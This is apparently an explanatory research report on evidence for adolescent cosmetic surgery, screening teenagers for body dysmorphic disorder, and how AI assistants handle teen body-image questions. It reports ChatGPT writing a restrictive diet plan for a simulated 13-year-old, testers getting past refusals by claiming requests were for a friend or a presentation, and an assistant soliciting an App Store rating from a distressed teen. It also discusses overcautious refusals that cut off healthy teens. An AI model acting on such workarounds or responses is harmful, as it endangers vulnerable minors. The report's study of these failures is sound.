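**Breast reduction** has the best evidence. Nuzzi, Firriolo and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Reduction Mammaplasty on Quality of Life in Adolescents With Macromastia*, compared 102 patients aged 12 to 21 with 84 young women who did not have overly large breasts. Before surgery, the patients had more pain, lower self-esteem and a worse quality of life. Afterward, they scored about as well as the comparison group, and the researchers followed some of them for up to five years. The study can't show exactly how much of the gain came from the operation, because the comparison group had never needed one.

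Smaller studies have found similar results. In *Corrective Breast Surgery in Adolescents and Young Adults*, 18 breast reduction patients with an average age of 17.7 answered the BREAST-Q, a standard questionnaire on how patients feel about their breasts and their physical, social and sexual wellbeing. Scores improved in every area, and the median satisfaction with the outcome was 100 out of 100. But the researchers looked back at patients who had already had surgery, and 18 people are too few to estimate how often the operation goes badly.

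Breast reduction also has drawbacks that a 16-year-old may find hard to weigh against its benefits. *The Impact of Higher BMI on Wound Complications Following Adolescent Breast Reduction* cites a survey of women who had the operation between 1985 and 2005, before they turned 21. Their pain and skin rashes improved, and they found it easier to buy clothes, join activities and fit in with their peers. Some also reported less feeling in their nipples and difficulty breastfeeding. The paper's own analysis of 1,215 adolescent cases linked a higher body mass index to wound complications. An assistant should mention this link carefully, because a girl who is anxious about her body might take it as a reason to diet hard before surgery.

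Delaying breast reduction also has drawbacks. *Outcomes of Reduction Mammaplasty in Adolescents vs Average-Age Patients* (Hajebian, Puyana and colleagues, 2024) points out that symptoms usually begin at puberty, yet most women have the operation in their forties. Someone who waits that long may spend decades in pain. The researchers also note that results for adolescents come from only a few institutions. Their own study covered 141 patients at one centre, counted anyone from 10 to 24 as adolescent, and followed patients for up to a year.

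**Male breast tissue removal** treats gynaecomastia, in which a boy grows noticeable breast tissue. The condition is common in puberty and usually goes away within a couple of years, so many boys who ask about surgery will never need it. Some drugs, including anabolic steroids, can also cause it. *Corrective Breast Surgery in Adolescents and Young Adults* included ten gynaecomastia patients with an average age of 18. Nearly all of them seem to have been very satisfied, since even the lower quartile of satisfaction scores was 100 out of 100. This is encouraging, but ten patients are too few to show how often people regret the operation. Nuzzi's team also found a better quality of life after surgery in a 2018 study of adolescent boys.

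**Ear correction** pins back ears that stick out. Children often have it because other children tease them about their ears. *Psychological and Social Outcome of Prominent Ear Correction in Children* (Bradbury, Hewison and Timmons, 1992) assessed 30 British children before the operation and again a year later. About nine in ten reported greater wellbeing. The study did not compare them with similar children who waited. Most patients also have this operation well before they are 13, so the result may not apply to a 16-year-old who has only recently begun to hate their ears.

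The evidence on **nose surgery** in adolescents is weaker than its popularity would suggest. Most of it comes from surgeons reviewing their own patients, often by asking whether they are satisfied. Some studies combine patients who have trouble breathing through the nose with patients who only dislike a bump, so a teenager can't learn much from them about their own prospects. The uncertainty is more serious than it is for ear surgery because the nose is one of the most common worries among people with body dysmorphic disorder (BDD).

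ASPS is more confident than this evidence justifies when it writes that teenagers "frequently gain self-esteem and confidence" once their physical problems are corrected. The society represents surgeons, who are paid for these operations. Its claim may still be right, but a before-and-after comparison can easily make surgery look more effective than it is. Teenagers tend to seek an operation when they feel at their worst, and many would feel better a year later without one. Unhappy patients may also be less willing to fill in their surgeon's questionnaire. A trial comparing teenagers who have surgery immediately with similar teenagers on a waiting list would help show how much of the improvement is due to surgery, at least over the first year.

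I still expect breast reduction to help most girls with clear physical symptoms. Reducing the weight of the chest relieves strain on the back, and results are similar across studies in different places. There is no similar mechanical reason to expect that straightening a nose would make someone happier.

### What happens when the patient has BDD

People with BDD often get cosmetic treatment, but it seldom helps the disorder. For *Surgical and Nonpsychiatric Medical Treatment of Patients With Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, Phillips, Grant and colleagues (2001) interviewed 250 adults and 39 children and adolescents with BDD. About two-thirds of the adults had received treatment for the flaws they saw in themselves, most often from a dermatologist, and 23% had had surgery. These treatments rarely improved their BDD. The results were similar in the younger patients, for whom there is little other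 direct evidence.

*Surgical and Minimally Invasive Cosmetic Procedures Among Persons With Body Dysmorphic Disorder* (Crerand, Menard and Phillips, 2010) found that only about 2% of surgeries and injections led to a lasting improvement in the patient's BDD overall. Patients sometimes worried less about the treated feature, but they usually still had the disorder.

One reason is that the patient's worry can shift to another part of the body. In a study published in 2000, the British psychiatrist David Veale asked 25 patients with BDD about the 46 cosmetic procedures they had had. The worry shifted after about half of the procedures. Patients were least satisfied with nose surgery and tended to be happier with ear correction and breast surgery. A person with BDD can therefore be pleased with an operation and still be ill. *Body Dysmorphic Disorder and Cosmetic Surgery* (Tignol and colleagues,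 2007) followed up people five years after they had asked a surgeon to correct a minimal defect. Seven people with BDD had gone ahead with surgery, and six of them still had BDD.

The studies by Phillips, Crerand and Veale probably make surgery look worse than it is. Their participants had BDD at the time of the interview, and many were recruited through psychiatric services, so people whose BDD had disappeared after surgery were left out. The participants also had to remember how they felt before procedures that may have taken place years earlier.

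Studies that recruit patients when they come for surgery avoid this problem, and one of them had very different results. *Patients With Mild to Moderate Body Dysmorphic Disorder May Benefit From Rhinoplasty* (Felix, de Brito and colleagues, 2014) reports that a year after nose surgery, 81% of the 31 patients it followed in Brazil no longer had BDD and 90% were satisfied. The study had no comparison group and left out severe cases. Some of the patients may also have had flaws that other people would notice, and under a strict reading of the criteria, they would not have had BDD in the first place.

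In *A Critical Review of Cosmetic Treatment Outcomes in Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, Bowyer, Krebs and colleagues (2016) weighed both kinds of study and concluded that most people with BDD do poorly after cosmetic treatment, but that some with mild BDD and a single, localised concern might benefit. That seems right, but it gives little support to operating on teenagers, because nearly all the patients in these studies were adults and nobody has shown how to identify in advance the few adolescents whose BDD would go away.

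The evidence on treating BDD also favours CBT over surgery. In small randomised trials with young people, CBT worked better than a comparison treatment, but no such trial has tested cosmetic surgery for BDD. A 15-year-old who tries CBT first can still have surgery later, whereas one who has a nose operation first can't get her old nose back if she starts worrying about her chin instead.

### Surgery for gender dysphoria

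Gender dysphoria is distress because a person's gender identity does not match their sex. Unlike BDD, it does not depend on a distorted view of one's looks. A transgender boy who is distressed by his breasts is not mistaken about having them. Psychiatrists treat the two as separate diagnoses, although one person can have both. The Medical Board of Australia does not count gender affirmation surgery as cosmetic, so its rules for cosmetic surgery do not apply to it.

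Medical bodies disagree about whether minors should have gender-related surgery. The American Society of Plastic Surgeons' *Position Statement on Gender Surgery for Children and Adolescents* (2026) recommends delaying chest, genital and facial surgery until the patient is at least 19. The 2022 edition of the World Professional Association for Transgender Health's *Standards of Care* allows some operations for some adolescents after a thorough individual assessment. The Endocrine Society's 2017 guideline advises waiting until at least 18 for genital surgery that removes reproductive organs, but leaves the timing of chest surgery to clinical judgement.

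ASPS bases its position on reviews that found little certainty about the benefits, including the Cass Review, which the NHS commissioned in England, and a 2025 report from the US Department of Health and Human Services. ASPS also argues that the operations are irreversible and that clinicians can't reliably tell which young people's dysphoria will last. The American Academy of Pediatrics objects that the US government report misrepresents medical opinion. Supporters of access also argue that delay harms adolescents in lasting distress, and that when evidence is weak, clinicians should decide carefully case by case instead of applying a fixed age.

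The evidence for breast reduction in teenagers is also weak. ASPS partly acknowledges this when it writes that many recommendations in plastic surgery rest on weaker evidence than those in other specialties. But it argues that breast reduction relieves observable symptoms, such as pain, and doesn't depend on predicting how a young person's identity will develop. Critics can answer that relief from distress is also a legitimate medical benefit. The statement is the society's interpretation of other people's reviews, not a clinical guideline, which would have required its own formal process.

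The law varies even more than the medical advice. By 2025 about half of US states had banned or restricted gender-related medical treatment for minors, and that June the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban on puberty blockers and hormones for this purpose. ASPS advises delaying surgery but opposes criminal penalties for doctors, and it tells its members to check their state's law. The NHS in England does not offer gender-related surgery to patients under 18.

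## Can body dysmorphic disorder be screened for in a conversation?

An assistant can ask a teenager the same short questions that clinicians use to look for body dysmorphic disorder, and the answers would be informative. But most teenagers who gave worrying answers would not have the disorder, because it is uncommon and the questions also pick up ordinary unhappiness about looks. A worrying answer is a good reason to ask another question or gently suggest seeing a doctor, but it can't support a diagnosis.

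### What the questionnaires ask

Screening is a quick test to decide who needs a full assessment. Clinicians screen for BDD before cosmetic procedures because the procedures seldom help people who have it, and because patients may not mention it. The BDD Foundation warns in a card for GPs that people with BDD often struggle to disclose their anxiety unless someone asks directly.

The Body Dysmorphic Disorder Questionnaire takes one to five minutes, according to the trade magazine Plastic Surgery Practice. Respondents first say whether they are preoccupied with some part of their appearance. Those who say yes answer questions about distress, avoidance, and problems at work, at school or with friends. They also report how long they think about the flaw each day, and more than an hour suggests body dysmorphic disorder (BDD). One answer can point to either BDD or an eating disorder, and a clinician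 then has to work out which.

A screening test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disorder whom it catches, and its specificity is the share of people without the disorder whom it correctly clears. *Epidemiology of body dysmorphic disorder among adolescents* (Rajabi, Kamran and Joukar KamalAbadi, 2022) summarizes the first three results below. The fourth is from *Reliability and Validity of the Self-Report Chinese Version*, and the last, for a version written for cosmetic surgery (BDDQ-AS), is from *Body Dysmorphic Disorder in aesthetic rhinoplasty* (2016).

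| Questionnaire | People tested | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDDQ | 66 psychiatric outpatients | 100% | 89% |
| BDDQ | 122 psychiatric inpatients | 100% | 93% |
| BDDQ, slightly modified | 46 dermatology patients | 100% | 92% |
| BDDQ, Chinese translation | 222 plastic surgery patients | 100% | 93% |
| BDDQ-AS | 116 nose surgery patients | 89.6% | 81.4% |

The reported sensitivities of 100% are probably overestimates. If a study includes 15 people with BDD and the questionnaire identifies all of them, its true sensitivity could still be as low as about 80%. The BDDQ-AS has a different weakness because its developers compared it with a symptom severity scale instead of a diagnostic interview. Pereira, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence-based review*, also found limitations in its validation.

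None of these figures is for adolescents alone. The BDDQ has an adolescent version with four yes-or-no questions, but *Paediatric Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder and Comorbid Body Dysmorphic Disorder* gives the adult version's sensitivity and specificity for it. For young people, the paper cites only evidence that answers to the questions are consistent with one another and that scores differ between groups as expected.

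The Cosmetic Procedure Screening Questionnaire (COPS) also measures how severe the symptoms are. People name the features that bother them and then answer nine questions, each scored from 0 to 8, for a total of up to 72. The questions cover how often they check the feature, how ugly they find it, how much it distresses them, and whether it interferes with dating, work and friendships. In adults, a score of 40 or more indicates clinically significant symptoms.

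The youth version of COPS asks about school instead of work. *A Psychometric Evaluation of the Body Image Questionnaire Child and Adolescent Version* (Blacker, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores of 479 pupils aged 14 to 18 at London schools with those of 118 young people diagnosed with BDD. The patients averaged 54 and the pupils 22, but the researchers say that a cut-off for adolescents still has to be worked out, so there is no sound sensitivity or specificity figure for this age group.

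The Appearance Anxiety Inventory has ten questions about habits and thoughts, such as comparing oneself with others, hiding a feature or avoiding people. NovoPsych, which provides questionnaires to clinicians, uses a cut-off of 21 out of 40. It calculated the cut-off from the typical scores of people with and without body dysmorphic disorder, but did not check how many people the cut-off would classify correctly.

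In *Psychometric validation of the Appearance Anxiety Inventory*, Surjadinata, Hanley and colleagues (2025) gave the inventory to 195 people aged 12 to 21. Those with clinically significant symptoms of body dysmorphic disorder scored 1.87 standard deviations higher on average than the rest. A rough estimate based on that difference is that a cut-off halfway between the two averages would correctly classify a little over 80% of the people in each group, assuming both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

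Questionnaires also differ in how many people they flag. In *To Inject or to Reject?*, a study of people having cosmetic dermatology treatment, COPS flagged 30 participants as at high risk of BDD, and the Appearance Anxiety Inventory flagged 46 of the same group.

The questions that would fit most easily into a conversation come from NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the NHS. It tells health professionals to ask people at higher risk:

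- whether they worry a lot about how they look and wish they could think about it less
- what their specific concerns are
- how many hours a day their appearance is on their mind (more than one is excessive)
- what effect this has on their life
- whether it makes it hard to work or be with friends.

NICE gives no sensitivity or specificity for these questions. One advantage is that people with poor insight can still answer them truthfully. For example, a boy who is certain his jaw is deformed can say that he thinks about it for four hours a day without agreeing that he might be wrong about it.

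### How often a positive result is right

A test's positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct. It depends on how common the disorder is among the people who take the test, as well as on the test's accuracy:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose 1,000 adolescents answer a questionnaire with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, which are round numbers within the range of the published results. If 2% of the adolescents have BDD, as in the English survey, 19 of those 20 will screen positive. So will 98 of the 980 who don't have BDD. Only 19 of the 117 positive results, or about 16%, will be correct.

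If the same questionnaire went to 1,000 people of whom 15% had BDD, it would catch about 142 of the 150 people with BDD and wrongly flag 85 others, so about 63% of positive results would be right. The 15% rate is close to that found at a facial surgery clinic. Plastic Surgery Practice reports that interviews confirmed BDD in 13.1% of adult cosmetic patients there. The table repeats the calculation with the strongest and weakest published results.

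| Sensitivity and specificity | Positives that are right at 2% prevalence | At 15% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 90% (the example above) | 16% | 63% |
| 100% and 93% (BDDQ, Chinese translation) | 23% | 72% |
| 89.6% and 81.4% (BDDQ-AS) | 9% | 46% |

About 64 of the 479 London pupils scored 40 or more on the youth version of COPS. If BDD was as common among the pupils as in the English survey, about nine of the 479 had it. Even if all nine scored 40 or more, only roughly one in seven of the pupils with such scores would have BDD.

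Blacker and colleagues suggest several reasons for the excess. Pupils who were anxious about their looks may have been keener to take part, in which case more than nine may have had BDD. The adult cut-off may also be too low for teenagers, many of whom worry about their looks without being ill. And the questions may pick up eating disorders or distress about a visible problem such as acne.

Nobody knows how common BDD is among adolescents who ask an assistant about their looks. The rate is probably above 2%, but even surveys of schoolchildren give different rates. Rajabi and colleagues, who used the BDDQ along with diagnostic criteria and an interview, found BDD in 10.4% of 500 pupils in Shiraz, Iran. At that rate, about half of those who screen positive in the example would have BDD.

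### What a positive sign justifies

Even at 2% prevalence, a positive result is worth acting on, because a teenager who screens positive in the example is about eight times as likely to have BDD as one picked at random. That justifies a small step that does little harm if the result is wrong, such as asking how much the worry gets in the way of school or friends.

A second question can help a great deal. If it were as accurate as the first and completely independent of it, it would flag about 18 of the 19 adolescents who have BDD and about 10 of the 98 who don't. Roughly 65% of those who were positive on both questions would have the disorder. In practice the gain would be smaller, because someone who exaggerates or misunderstands one question may do the same with the next. An assistant has to ask follow-up questions to get this benefit, and ChatGPT no longer asks them in its teen mode.

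NICE reserves its screening questions for people at higher risk, such as those with depression, social phobia or an eating disorder, and for people with mild blemishes who want a cosmetic or dermatological procedure. An assistant could follow the same principle. It has reason to ask a 16-year-old how much time she spends thinking about her nose if she wants surgery on it and her friends say it is fine, but no reason to ask a boy who wants a haircut for a wedding how much he thinks about his hair.

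An assistant also sees some behaviour that people would have to report themselves on a form. If a girl uploads six photos of her nose in an evening, the assistant can see the repetition without asking her to estimate how often she checks it. But she might have an innocent reason, such as comparing glasses.

Questions about thoughts and habits can't establish whether the perceived flaw is slight. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, says a clinician needs to confirm that it is, along with the other criteria for BDD. *Do I have BDD?*, the BDD Foundation's online version of COPS, tells users that it assumes they have no easily noticeable defect. It also tells them that only a trained health professional can diagnose BDD.

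If an assistant asked for a photo, it would be judging the teenager's face, which may feed the worry. It should leave that part of the assessment to someone who can see the teenager in person. NICE says that people with suspected BDD who want cosmetic surgery or dermatological treatment should see a mental health professional with specific expertise in the disorder.

### Detecting BDD from text and photos

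Some doctors hope that AI could spot BDD without a questionnaire. In *Detecting body dysmorphic disorder in the age of algorithms*, Haykal and Kroumpouzos (2025) propose three sources of evidence for use in cosmetic clinics. Software could check a patient's phone for frequent use of face filters and editing apps. A language model could look for repetitive wording, intense emotion and harsh self-descriptions. An image model could measure the symmetry or proportions of the face and flag patients whose dissatisfaction doesn't seem to match those measurements.

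The article is a commentary and doesn't measure how well its proposals work. The language proposal is the most plausible for an assistant, since it already has the text. The image proposal is less convincing because measurements of a face are a poor substitute for how it looks to other people. A symmetrical face can have a scar that everyone notices, and an asymmetrical one can look ordinary. Haykal and Kroumpouzos warn that models trained on filtered or idealised images could confirm a patient's distorted view. They want AI to prompt a clinician to look more closely rather than make the diagnosis itself.

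Research on detecting mental illness from text has concentrated on conditions other than body dysmorphic disorder. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes work on depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, including models that look for signs of depression in a text's mood, wording and topics. *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) reports that eating disorders have received less attention. It tested four open-source language models, alone and in combination, by comparing their labels for Reddit posts about dieting and eating disorders with labels from people.

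Another project, *BigTokDetect* (2025), aims to detect TikTok videos that promote "bigorexia", an informal name for muscle dysmorphia. Clinicians at the University of California, Los Angeles labelled the material. Both projects classify posts, but a healthy boy can share a video that glorifies extreme bulking, and a boy with muscle dysmorphia may post nothing. To find out whether a model can detect the disorder, researchers would need to compare its classifications with clinical assessments of the people who wrote the messages.

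Detecting signs of body dysmorphic disorder would do little for a teenager if the assistant then helped with an unsafe request anyway. Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, worked with eating disorder clinicians to test how chat systems respond to prompts with different degrees of risk. They found that particular wording made unsafe responses more likely, and they describe models that adapt uncritically to dangerous requests. A cue that should make an assistant more careful can therefore make it less careful.

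Low prevalence would also be a problem for any detector. If a company ran one as accurate as the questionnaire in the example on every teenager's conversations, including those about homework, about five out of six alarms would be false.

### Privacy, false answers and labels

Haykal and Kroumpouzos argue that clinics should get explicit consent before AI analyses a patient's words, behaviour or photos, and that patients who decline should get the same access to care. Hidden screening by an assistant would fall well short of that standard, because a 15-year-old who asks about acne has not agreed to let a company infer that she may have a psychiatric disorder, let alone store that guess. Asking her how much the acne bothers her is much less intrusive, because she can see the question and ignore it. But the company may keep her answer, so privacy is still a reason to ask only what the assistant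 needs to know.

Users may also learn which answers to give. The screening questions are public, and a patient who wants surgery has a reason to play down their distress to a surgeon. A teenager has less reason to mislead an assistant, which can't approve or refuse an operation. That changes if a worrying answer ends the conversation. A boy who loses access to advice after admitting that he thinks about his jaw for three hours a day will say twenty minutes next time. To get honest answers, an assistant should keep helping with the safe parts of a request whatever the teenager says.

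False alarms do more harm when the response to them is drastic. One question takes the 98 healthy adolescents in the example a few seconds, but if the assistant refuses to discuss noses with them or tells them they may be mentally ill, it treats all 98 badly in order to reach the 19 who have the disorder. Even harmless questions become irritating if the assistant asks them after every message about make-up, and teenagers may stop answering.

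Labels can do harm in other ways. If an assistant raises BDD, a girl with back pain from heavy breasts might conclude that nobody believes her, and a teenager with severe acne might put off seeing a dermatologist. Haykal and Kroumpouzos also worry that being flagged by an AI could stigmatise patients and damage their trust.

But never mentioning BDD also has a downside. NICE notes that many cases may go unrecognised, sometimes for years. A teenager who has never heard of BDD can't look up its treatment or ask a doctor about it. If she describes hours of checking and missed days at school, an assistant can tell her that some people get stuck in worries like this, that the problem has a name and a treatment, and that a doctor can help her find out whether she has it. It can say this without claiming that she has the disorder or that her nose looks fine.

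## What are assistants told to do with these questions, and what do they do?

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to steer teenagers away from crash diets, steroids and ratings of their looks. When testers posed as a 13-year-old with an eating disorder in August and September 2026, ChatGPT mostly refused to help her harm herself. But no published test appears to measure what an assistant does when a teenager asks for a rating out of ten or whether to have a nose job.

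### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a long document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The company trains its models to follow the document, but they don't always do so. In December 2025 it added the Under-18 Principles, which apply to users aged 13 to 17. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments behind the principles:

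- Put teenagers' safety first, even when that conflicts with other goals.
- Encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help.
- Treat teenagers as teenagers, without talking down to them or treating them as adults.
- Be clear about what they can expect.

Questions about cosmetic procedures can bring the first commitment into conflict with the third. Suppose a 16-year-old asks how a surgeon reshapes a nose. A full answer respects her ability to understand it, but a guarded one might protect her if she has body dysmorphic disorder (BDD). The principles put safety first, but a description of an operation isn't dangerous in the way a crash diet is, so the assistant still has to judge whether the answer would put this particular girl at risk.

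OpenAI also tells ChatGPT to take extra care with teenagers on subjects that include body image, disordered eating, dangerous activities and substances, and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. The list clearly covers steroids but doesn't name cosmetic surgery, so ChatGPT has to classify a question about a nose job as body image, medicine or both.

According to the news site CW Pakistan, the Model Spec covers teenagers who ask how to get a "manly" look or a "comic book" physique. ChatGPT should direct them away from steroids, extreme bulking and overtraining, and suggest balanced meals, regular sleep and supervised exercise. It should also recommend professionals such as doctors, dietitians or certified coaches.

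This is good advice for a boy who has just joined a gym. It may help a boy with muscle dysmorphia less. He may already exercise for hours a day, and then advice to exercise regularly doesn't address his problem. ChatGPT would have to ask how much he trains, or why he wants to be bigger, to tell the two boys apart.

OpenAI's Teen Safety Blueprint, published in November 2025, is more specific about looks. It opposes appearance ratings, body comparisons and restrictive diet coaching for under-18s. OpenAI presents the blueprint as a guide to its own products and a model for the industry. The objection to ratings fits what clinicians report about BDD, and it is easy to apply. If a 14-year-old uploads a selfie and asks for a rating, the assistant should not give one.

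Some requests are harder to classify. A girl who asks which of two haircuts suits her face wants an opinion on her looks, but few people would call the answer a harmful rating. A boy who asks whether his shoulders are narrow for his height wants a body comparison, even if he phrases it as a question about statistics.

OpenAI updated its under-18 rules when it launched the teenage version of ChatGPT in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The rule on dependence comes closest to covering reassurance seeking, but a teenager can depend on an assistant's verdict about her skin without feeling attached to the assistant. OpenAI's announcements don't mention users who repeatedly ask the same question about their looks.

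The Youth AI Safety Institute notes that the rules also forbid ChatGPT from helping a minor hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver. This matters for body image because people with BDD and eating disorders often hide what they do. OpenAI's help centre also lists "content that promotes extreme beauty standards" among the topics that the teenage version handles with extra care.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The protections for teenagers probably did not change much, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and in practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.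 The physique example has the same weakness, since hardly anyone thinks an assistant should recommend steroids to a 15-year-old. Reasonable people do disagree about how much an assistant should tell a girl of that age about nose surgery.

### From written rules to replies

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (a safety report that a developer publishes with a model), describes how the company builds its rules for teenagers into the product. OpenAI trains the model on extra safety data so that it applies stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and body image. The company also adds protections around the model, such as filters for sensitive content and parental controls.

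OpenAI also has its models refuse teenagers more readily than adults on some subjects, including eating disorders and age-restricted goods and services. An adult and a 15-year-old can therefore ask the same model the same question about fasting and get different answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the company built the under-18 rules into post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds to people, in the hope of making the limits more consistent. These rules apply only when ChatGPT treats the user as a teenager.

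Many teenagers also use apps that other companies have built on AI models. In March 2026, OpenAI released six written safety policies for those companies, including one on "harmful body ideals and behaviors". OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) explains how they work. A developer gives the policy and a piece of text to a model called gpt-oss-safeguard. The model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy and returns a decision, which the developer can use to block a message before a teenager sees it or to look for problems in past conversations.

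How well such a filter works depends heavily on how the policy defines harm. With too broad a definition, the filter will block a girl's question about whether a celebrity's diet is dangerous, along with the post that recommended the diet. It will miss a chatbot that tells boys their jaws are inadequate but never mentions food if the definition is too narrow. OpenAI acknowledges that even experienced teams struggle to write such rules precisely. It calls its policies a starting point, and developers do not have to use them.

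A policy on harmful body ideals seems to cover Looksmaxxing GPT, but a filter might not have caught everything the chatbot did. An insult such as "subhuman" is easy to spot, but a reply that lists the price of jaw implants looks much like ordinary medical information.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic bars under-18s from its own Claude app but lets other companies build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards. Some teenagers will also lie about their age to use Claude directly. The 2025 version of Anthropic's usage policy forbids using Claude to promote unhealthy or unattainable beauty standards to people of any age, and lists critiques of someone's body shape or size as an example. Taken literally, that would also rule out many of the harsh ratings that adults request.

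Google lets teenagers use Gemini. Its guidelines for the Gemini app forbid instructions for self-harm, including eating disorders. This rule protects a girl who asks how to starve herself, but it has little bearing on questions about appearance, such as whether her nose is too wide.

Meta took a stricter line after criticism of its chatbots in August 2025, announcing that it was training them not to discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with teenagers and to direct teenagers to expert resources instead. In October 2025 it added that its AI should avoid giving teenagers answers that would be out of place in a PG-13 film. Film ratings are a poor guide to cosmetic questions, because a polite conversation about lip fillers would be acceptable in a PG-13 film but could still be bad for a 14-year-old who thinks about her lips all day.

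The main difference between the companies is therefore that Anthropic relies on keeping teenagers out of its app, while OpenAI admits them and writes separate rules for them. Meta's 2025 policy on disordered eating was to refuse to discuss it and refer teenagers to other sources of help. OpenAI's approach to questions about physique gives teenagers more usable information, because ChatGPT still answers the safe part of the question.

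### ChatGPT in 2025

*Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), describes the best-known early test of ChatGPT with simulated teenagers. The three invented 13-year-olds were Bridget, who was depressed and had suicidal thoughts; Brad, who wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs; and Sophie, who was unhappy with her appearance and fixated on losing weight.

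Researchers opened an account for each persona and talked to ChatGPT for up to two hours. Within 20 minutes, ChatGPT had written a dangerously restrictive diet plan. When it refused a request, the researchers could often get an answer by claiming the information was for a friend or a presentation.

CCDH then repeated the test on a larger scale. It wrote 20 prompts for each persona and sent all 60 to the model 20 times, which produced 1,200 responses. It judged 53% of them harmful. Almost half of the harmful responses also included follow-up suggestions, some of which encouraged the user to go further into the harmful subject.

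The 53% figure covers suicide, drugs and eating disorders together, so it isn't the failure rate for Sophie's questions. It comes from only 60 different prompts, which CCDH chose to probe for harmful answers. The researchers ran the repeated test through the model's developer interface rather than the app, so the replies may not match what a 13-year-old would have seen.

These results are now weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves, because OpenAI has introduced parental controls, the Under-18 Principles, a separate experience for teenagers and several new models since CCDH published them. The study still shows how easily a girl who hated her looks could have gotten a harmful diet in 2025 from an assistant that was already popular with people her age.

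### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

The most thorough independent test of a general assistant with teenagers is the 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. Testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, roughly half before ChatGPT for Teens launched (13 July to 17 August) and half afterwards (25 August to 28 September). They used the same prompts and the same kinds of accounts in both rounds to see what the teenage version had changed.

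The battery included 390 different mental health prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance which prompts should get a crisis resource, such as a helpline. Testers recorded whether each reply contained one, and at least three experts rated the quality of ChatGPT's reply to each prompt.

ChatGPT did well on the content of its answers about eating disorders. In a sequence on an account registered to a 13-year-old, it refused to give her a minimum number of calories to restrict to, explain how to lose weight rapidly before a weigh-in, or help her hide her body checking from her mother. It recognised that her stopped period, near-fainting and fluttering heartbeat were signs of physical danger, and repeatedly told her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. The Institute's clinical reviewers judged much of the advice in crisis replies sound, and some of it better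 than in July.

The refusal about body checking is the most relevant to BDD, because people with either condition may check themselves and hide it. But the girl asked for help hiding it, and the Institute doesn't report what ChatGPT would have done if she had uploaded a photograph and asked it to do the checking for her.

Despite these good answers, the Institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. It gives that rating when a product fails on any of several severe harms, even if the rest of its behaviour is good. ChatGPT failed mainly because it did not refer enough teenagers in crisis to help. The Institute found that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate eating disorders. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reported that the guardrails were not working as promised. That is a fair description of several features,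 but ChatGPT mostly did refuse to give dangerous diet advice.

After the launch, ChatGPT's replies also became about half as long but harder to read, and it almost stopped asking questions. Both changes affect teenagers who ask about their bodies.

| Replies to the same mental health prompts | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading level, in US school grades | 8.1 | 9.7 |
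| At ninth-grade level or above | 35% | 64% |
| At eleventh-grade level or above | 5% | 17% |
| Contained a question (crisis prompts only) | Virtually all | 13% |
| Ended on a question (crisis prompts only) | 28% | 2% |

The reading levels come from the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the school grade a reader needs from the length of the sentences and words:

Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

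An American 13-year-old is usually in seventh or eighth grade, so the average reply went from roughly the right reading level to a year or two above it. Many users will be younger, or weaker readers than average for their age, and people read less well when they are frightened or hungry.

The formula can exaggerate the problem. In a 50-word reply, replacing "doctor" with "pediatrician" adds three syllables and raises the score by about 0.7 of a grade, although most American teenagers know what a pediatrician is. But some of the other language was difficult. ChatGPT wrote about "compensatory running", meaning exercise to make up for eating, and about electrolytes that affect heart rhythm. A 13-year-old might not realise that the effect on the heart is a reason to get help today.

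Asking fewer questions could matter even more for body image. Before the launch, ChatGPT would ask a girl with an eating disorder whether she felt faint or her heart was beating very fast at that moment. Her answers could show whether she needed emergency care or could wait for an appointment. With BDD, there may be no physical emergency, and a request for nose surgery can look the same whether or not the person asking is ill. The simplest way for an assistant to find out is to ask how much time she spends thinking about her nose.

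ChatGPT still encouraged teenagers to keep talking, ending some replies with offers such as helping the user work out what healthy eating looks like. Such offers can be useful, but the assistant learns nothing from them about the danger the user is in. An hour into one conversation about disordered eating, ChatGPT asked the teenager to rate it on the App Store.

The Institute also compared accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, and found no meaningful difference in the language, complexity or subjects of the replies. A single set of rules for ages 13 to 17 is simple to run, but it is poorly suited to questions about cosmetic procedures. A 17-year-old may be months away from being able to consent to surgery alone, while a 13-year-old's nose may still be growing.

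Testers using free accounts registered to 13-year-olds saw no advertisements, but they often saw product recommendations with photographs, prices and links to buy. The Institute doesn't break these recommendations down by type of product. If ChatGPT also makes them when a teenager asks about spots or wrinkles, it could encourage her to respond to a worry about her skin by buying products.

### How far the test can be trusted

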